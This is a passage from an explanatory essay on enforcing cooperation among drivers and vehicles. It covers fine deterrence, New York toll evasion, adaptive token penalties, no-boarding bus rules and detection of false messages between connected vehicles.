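The condition also assumes that a driver who is caught pays. If the city collects only 60% of its fines, the chance of paying falls from 5% to 3%, and the fine has to rise to €196.

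Wrongful fines also raise the fine needed to deter defection. If the city wrongly fines a share q of compliant trips, complying costs qF on average, so the condition becomes F ≥ g/(p − q). With p at 5% and q at 1%, the fine has to be €147, and honest drivers lose an average of €1.47 per trip. If the system accuses honest drivers as often as defectors, no fine deters anyone.

### Toll evasion in New York

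Manhattan's congestion charge is a real example of these problems. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) runs it, along with older tolls on bridges and tunnels. Cameras photograph the cars, so drivers can rarely pass unseen, but some evade the charge by using fake or unreadable "ghost plates" or ignoring the bill.

In 2024, New York raised the fine for covered or fake plates from $50–300 to $100–500 (Streetsblog, 2024). At the peak toll of $9, a $500 fine deters a driver who expects the police to catch at least 1.8% of trips. With a $100 fine, that share rises to 9%. Someone who drives into the zone 250 days a year avoids $2,250 in tolls, so the police would have to impose even the highest fine more than four times a year to cancel the gain.

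But repeat evaders risk more than this fine. By 11 February 2026, according to the MTA (2026), a joint task force had arrested 1,644 drivers and towed 6,774 vehicles with $60.8 million in unpaid tolls and fees, or about $9,000 per vehicle. The MTA estimates that the value of crossings with ghost plates rose from 2022 to 2024 and dipped slightly in 2025. It judges that the measures have slowed the growth of evasion but not reversed it.

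Unpaid bills have grown faster. Streetsblog's *MTA Demands Albany Deal With Toll Evasion Already* (2026) reports that drivers owed nearly $350 million on mailed toll invoices, up from $147 million in 2022. The MTA will still collect some of this money. For 2023, it told Streetsblog (2025) that it had recovered $128 million of $187 million in unpaid tolls. The remaining $59 million, plus $53 million in crossings it could not bill, brought the loss to about $112 million.

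None of these figures covers the congestion charge alone. Newsday asked the MTA for data on unbillable tolls in the zone and received no answer. To give some idea of scale, about 1.5% of the cars at the bridges and tunnels in 2023 had plates that the MTA could not bill, according to Streetsblog's *On Eve of Congestion Pricing, Plate Scams at NYC Bridge Tolls* (2024).

The charge has worked despite evasion on this scale. In its first year, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone and traffic fell by 11%, according to the MTA's *ICYMI* (2026). As on the two roads, the first few free-riders do little harm overall, although drivers who pay may resent them.

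Higher penalties also meet resistance. *Lawmakers, officials push state to 'End the Toll Trap' for motorists* (Long, 2026) describes a campaign by New York politicians to reduce the escalating fees on unpaid tolls. Some people are billed despite having done nothing wrong, such as a Long Island woman who kept getting tolls and tickets after somebody stole her plates, until a television station intervened (ABC7 New York, *7 On Your Side helps woman receiving needless traffic tickets*, 2026). Larger fines deter more evaders, but they also make such mistakes cost more for the people wrongly billed.

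### Who pays for the punishment?

New York can enforce its rules with taxpayer-funded police officers and tow trucks. A group without an authority has to rely on its members to punish one another, and punishment is itself a public good. An agent that complies with the protocol but leaves punishment to others is a second-order free-rider.

Suppose one of the ten agents in the public goods game defects, and any other agent can spend 1.5 to punish it severely enough that it complies in the next round. Its compliance adds 7 to the group's total, but the punisher receives only 1 of that and so loses 0.5 overall. The other eight agents gain 1 each without paying. If the defector complies for two rounds, the punisher receives 2, which is more than the 1.5 it spent, but each agent would still prefer that another agent do the punishing.

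The group could also punish agents that fail to punish, but this burdens the punishers too, so agents again have a reason to leave the job to others. People sometimes punish cheats anyway because they enjoy it, as the spiteful participants in the laboratory seem to. An owner would have little reason to design a vehicle to punish for its own sake.

Paying a specialist to enforce the rules is more dependable. In the two-road example, if the city checks 5% of the 50 drivers assigned to A and each check costs €10, enforcement costs an average of €25 a day, while the plan saves time worth €300. Fines can't cover the cost, because a fine that deters everyone brings in no money. The city has to use taxes or compulsory fees, since voluntary contributions would bring back the participation problem.

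The city could also pay drivers to report one another, which would save on inspectors. But a reward for each report gives drivers a reason to accuse people falsely, so the city would need to check the reports.

### Penalties that adjust to behaviour

To apply the deterrence condition, the operator must know what a driver gains by defecting and how the driver responds to a penalty. *Towards Achieving Cooperation Compliance of Human Drivers in Mixed Traffic* (Li and Cassandras, 2024) proposes a planner that adjusts the penalty instead. Drivers deposit tokens in a digital wallet before they set off. They get all the tokens back if they follow every request, and otherwise the planner keeps some.

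The planner scores compliance from 0 to 1 according to how closely a vehicle follows its recommended path. It then updates two penalties at each step:

- An individual penalty rises by β × (target − the driver's recent compliance).
- A collective penalty rises by α × (target − the average compliance of all vehicles).

The constants α and β set how quickly the planner reacts. With a target of 1 and β = 0.1, the individual penalty for a driver with a recent score of 0.7 rises by 0.03 per step. It stops rising when the driver's score reaches the target. In the model, both penalties make a driver more likely to comply.

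Li and Cassandras tested the method on an automated car that has to move into a faster lane to avoid a slow vehicle. The best gap is in front of a human driver, who has to slow down to let the car in. The table shows how long the manoeuvre took for different initial probabilities that this driver would comply.

| Starting chance of compliance | With penalties | Without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.70 seconds | Impossible |
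| 20% | 3.68 seconds | Impossible |
| 50% | 3.63 seconds | 3.65 seconds |
| 80% | 3.51 seconds | 3.51 seconds |

The penalties made the lane change possible when the driver was unwilling, but hardly mattered when the driver was already fairly likely to cooperate. A human driver would also have to notice a falling token balance and respond within about three seconds, which seems unrealistic, though an automated vehicle might manage it.

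The collective penalty also applied to another human driver, who had complied throughout. Li and Cassandras defend this as a way to encourage everyone to comply in future. But a driver who already complies cannot avoid the penalty by behaving better, so penalizing that driver does not remove any gain from deviating.

In *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to route choice, where drivers have more time to react. At each junction, the planner checks whether the driver took the recommended road. If not, it deducts tokens and recommends a new route from there. It keeps an estimate of the driver's chance of complying and looks for the smallest deduction that moves this estimate towards the target quickly enough.

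A simulation covered 1,000 trips on part of Boston's road network, with a target of 90% compliance. The chance of compliance rose from zero to about 90% after five junctions. The average trip time fell by 23%, from 1,342.9 seconds to 1,029.1, and the longest fell from 2,129.7 seconds to 1,340.1.

Much of this saving may come from better information. Drivers in the comparison case choose the route that would be quickest on empty roads, and a navigation app with live traffic data would correct some of their mistakes without any penalty. The test also shows only that the controller can steer simulated drivers who respond to deductions according to a formula the researchers chose, and real drivers may respond differently.

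Some drivers may not care about tokens. Li and colleagues compensate for these "stubborn" drivers by requiring more compliance from the rest. If 5% never comply, the others have to comply 94.7% of the time to keep the average at 90%. If more than 10% never comply, the average can't reach 90%. They present this adjustment as a response to unfairness, but it makes cooperative drivers make up for free-riders. It may also give drivers a reason to appear stubborn. For persistent offenders, Li and colleagues suggest real fines, expulsion or a ban from certain roads, all of which work only if somebody can enforce them.

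### Fines only when too many defect

An operator could also tolerate a few defectors and punish them only when there are too many. *No-boarding buses* (Saw and Chew, 2019) simulates this approach for passengers at a bus stop. A late bus has more people to pick up, so it takes longer to load and falls further behind, until the next bus catches up. To prevent this, the no-boarding rule lets passengers get off a late bus, but those at the stop are asked to wait for the next one. When everyone had to obey, the average wait in a system with two buses fell from 6 minutes 11 seconds to 3 minutes 47 seconds.

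Saw and Chew then let passengers board anyway. If the number who do so stays within a limit, they pay nothing. If it exceeds the limit, all of them pay a fine and those who waited get a rebate. Passengers don't know the limit. Each predicts from recent outcomes whether defectors will be fined, using whichever of their two rules of thumb has the better record.

| Defectors allowed | Average number of defectors | Share who defect | Added waiting time |
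|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 34.2% | 4.3 seconds |
| 5 | 5.1 | 43.2% | 5.0 seconds |
| 10 | 9.1 | 56.9% | 7.9 seconds |

The passengers learned to keep the number of defectors near the hidden limit, although they exceeded the lowest limit. Defecting is attractive when few others do it but becomes risky as more join in, so the number of defectors tends to correct itself. The limit still has to be low enough for the system to work despite the defectors. With three buses and a limit of 18, the buses bunched together again.

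Saw and Chew see the rule as a way to let people in a hurry board. But no passenger in the model is in more of a hurry than another, so nothing ensures that the places go to those who need them most. The passengers also count only wins and losses, so neither the size of the fine nor the value of the time saved affects their choices. The simulation therefore can't show how large a fine would have to be.

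### Detecting false messages from vehicles

A bus driver can see who boards, whereas a vehicle that receives a radio message has to judge whether it is true. Connected vehicles sign their messages with digital credentials, which prove that the sender is an authorised vehicle but not that what it reports is correct. Kargl (2021), in *Misbehavior Detection and Prevention in Connected, Automated Driving*, describes four types of check for this purpose:

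- Plausibility checks test whether a message could be true, for example whether a car could really have reached the position it reports.
- Consistency checks compare the message with other information, such as messages from nearby vehicles.
- Behavioural checks look for unusual patterns in what a vehicle sends.
- Trust-based checks take the sender's past reliability into account.

Vehicles can report suspicious senders to an authority, which can withdraw the senders' credentials so that other vehicles ignore them. This could be a severe penalty for a vehicle whose owner values priority at intersections or a place in a platoon. But withdrawal takes time, so the receiving vehicle has to protect itself from the message that has just arrived, for instance by discarding it or relying more on its own sensors. Kargl cites a simulation study in which a platoon that reacted more cautiously to suspicious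 data was safer but less efficient.

These checks cannot distinguish deliberate lies from sensor faults, so withdrawing a credential may punish an owner whose vehicle only needed a repair. Even an accurate check can flag more innocent vehicles than offenders when offenders are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 vehicles send false messages. A check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others identifies 9 offenders and about 20 innocent vehicles. If the authority requires two independent checks of this kind to agree, it still catches about 8 offenders but flags fewer than one innocent vehicle on average.

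Reports from several vehicles can provide such a second check, but only if they are independent. Cars may have the same faulty software, and the cars of one taxi company could all accuse a competitor. An authority therefore needs evidence it can examine, not just a count of accusations, and owners need a way to appeal.

Better evidence tends to mean less privacy. Vehicles can use temporary identities and change them often to prevent anyone from tracking a driver. But each change also breaks the link between a vehicle and its record, which trust-based checks, karma accounts and fines for repeated offences all depend on. As a compromise, one office could hold the reports and another the list of real identities, and they could match the two only when the evidence against a vehicle is strong. Neither office could then track a driver alone, although they could still do so together.
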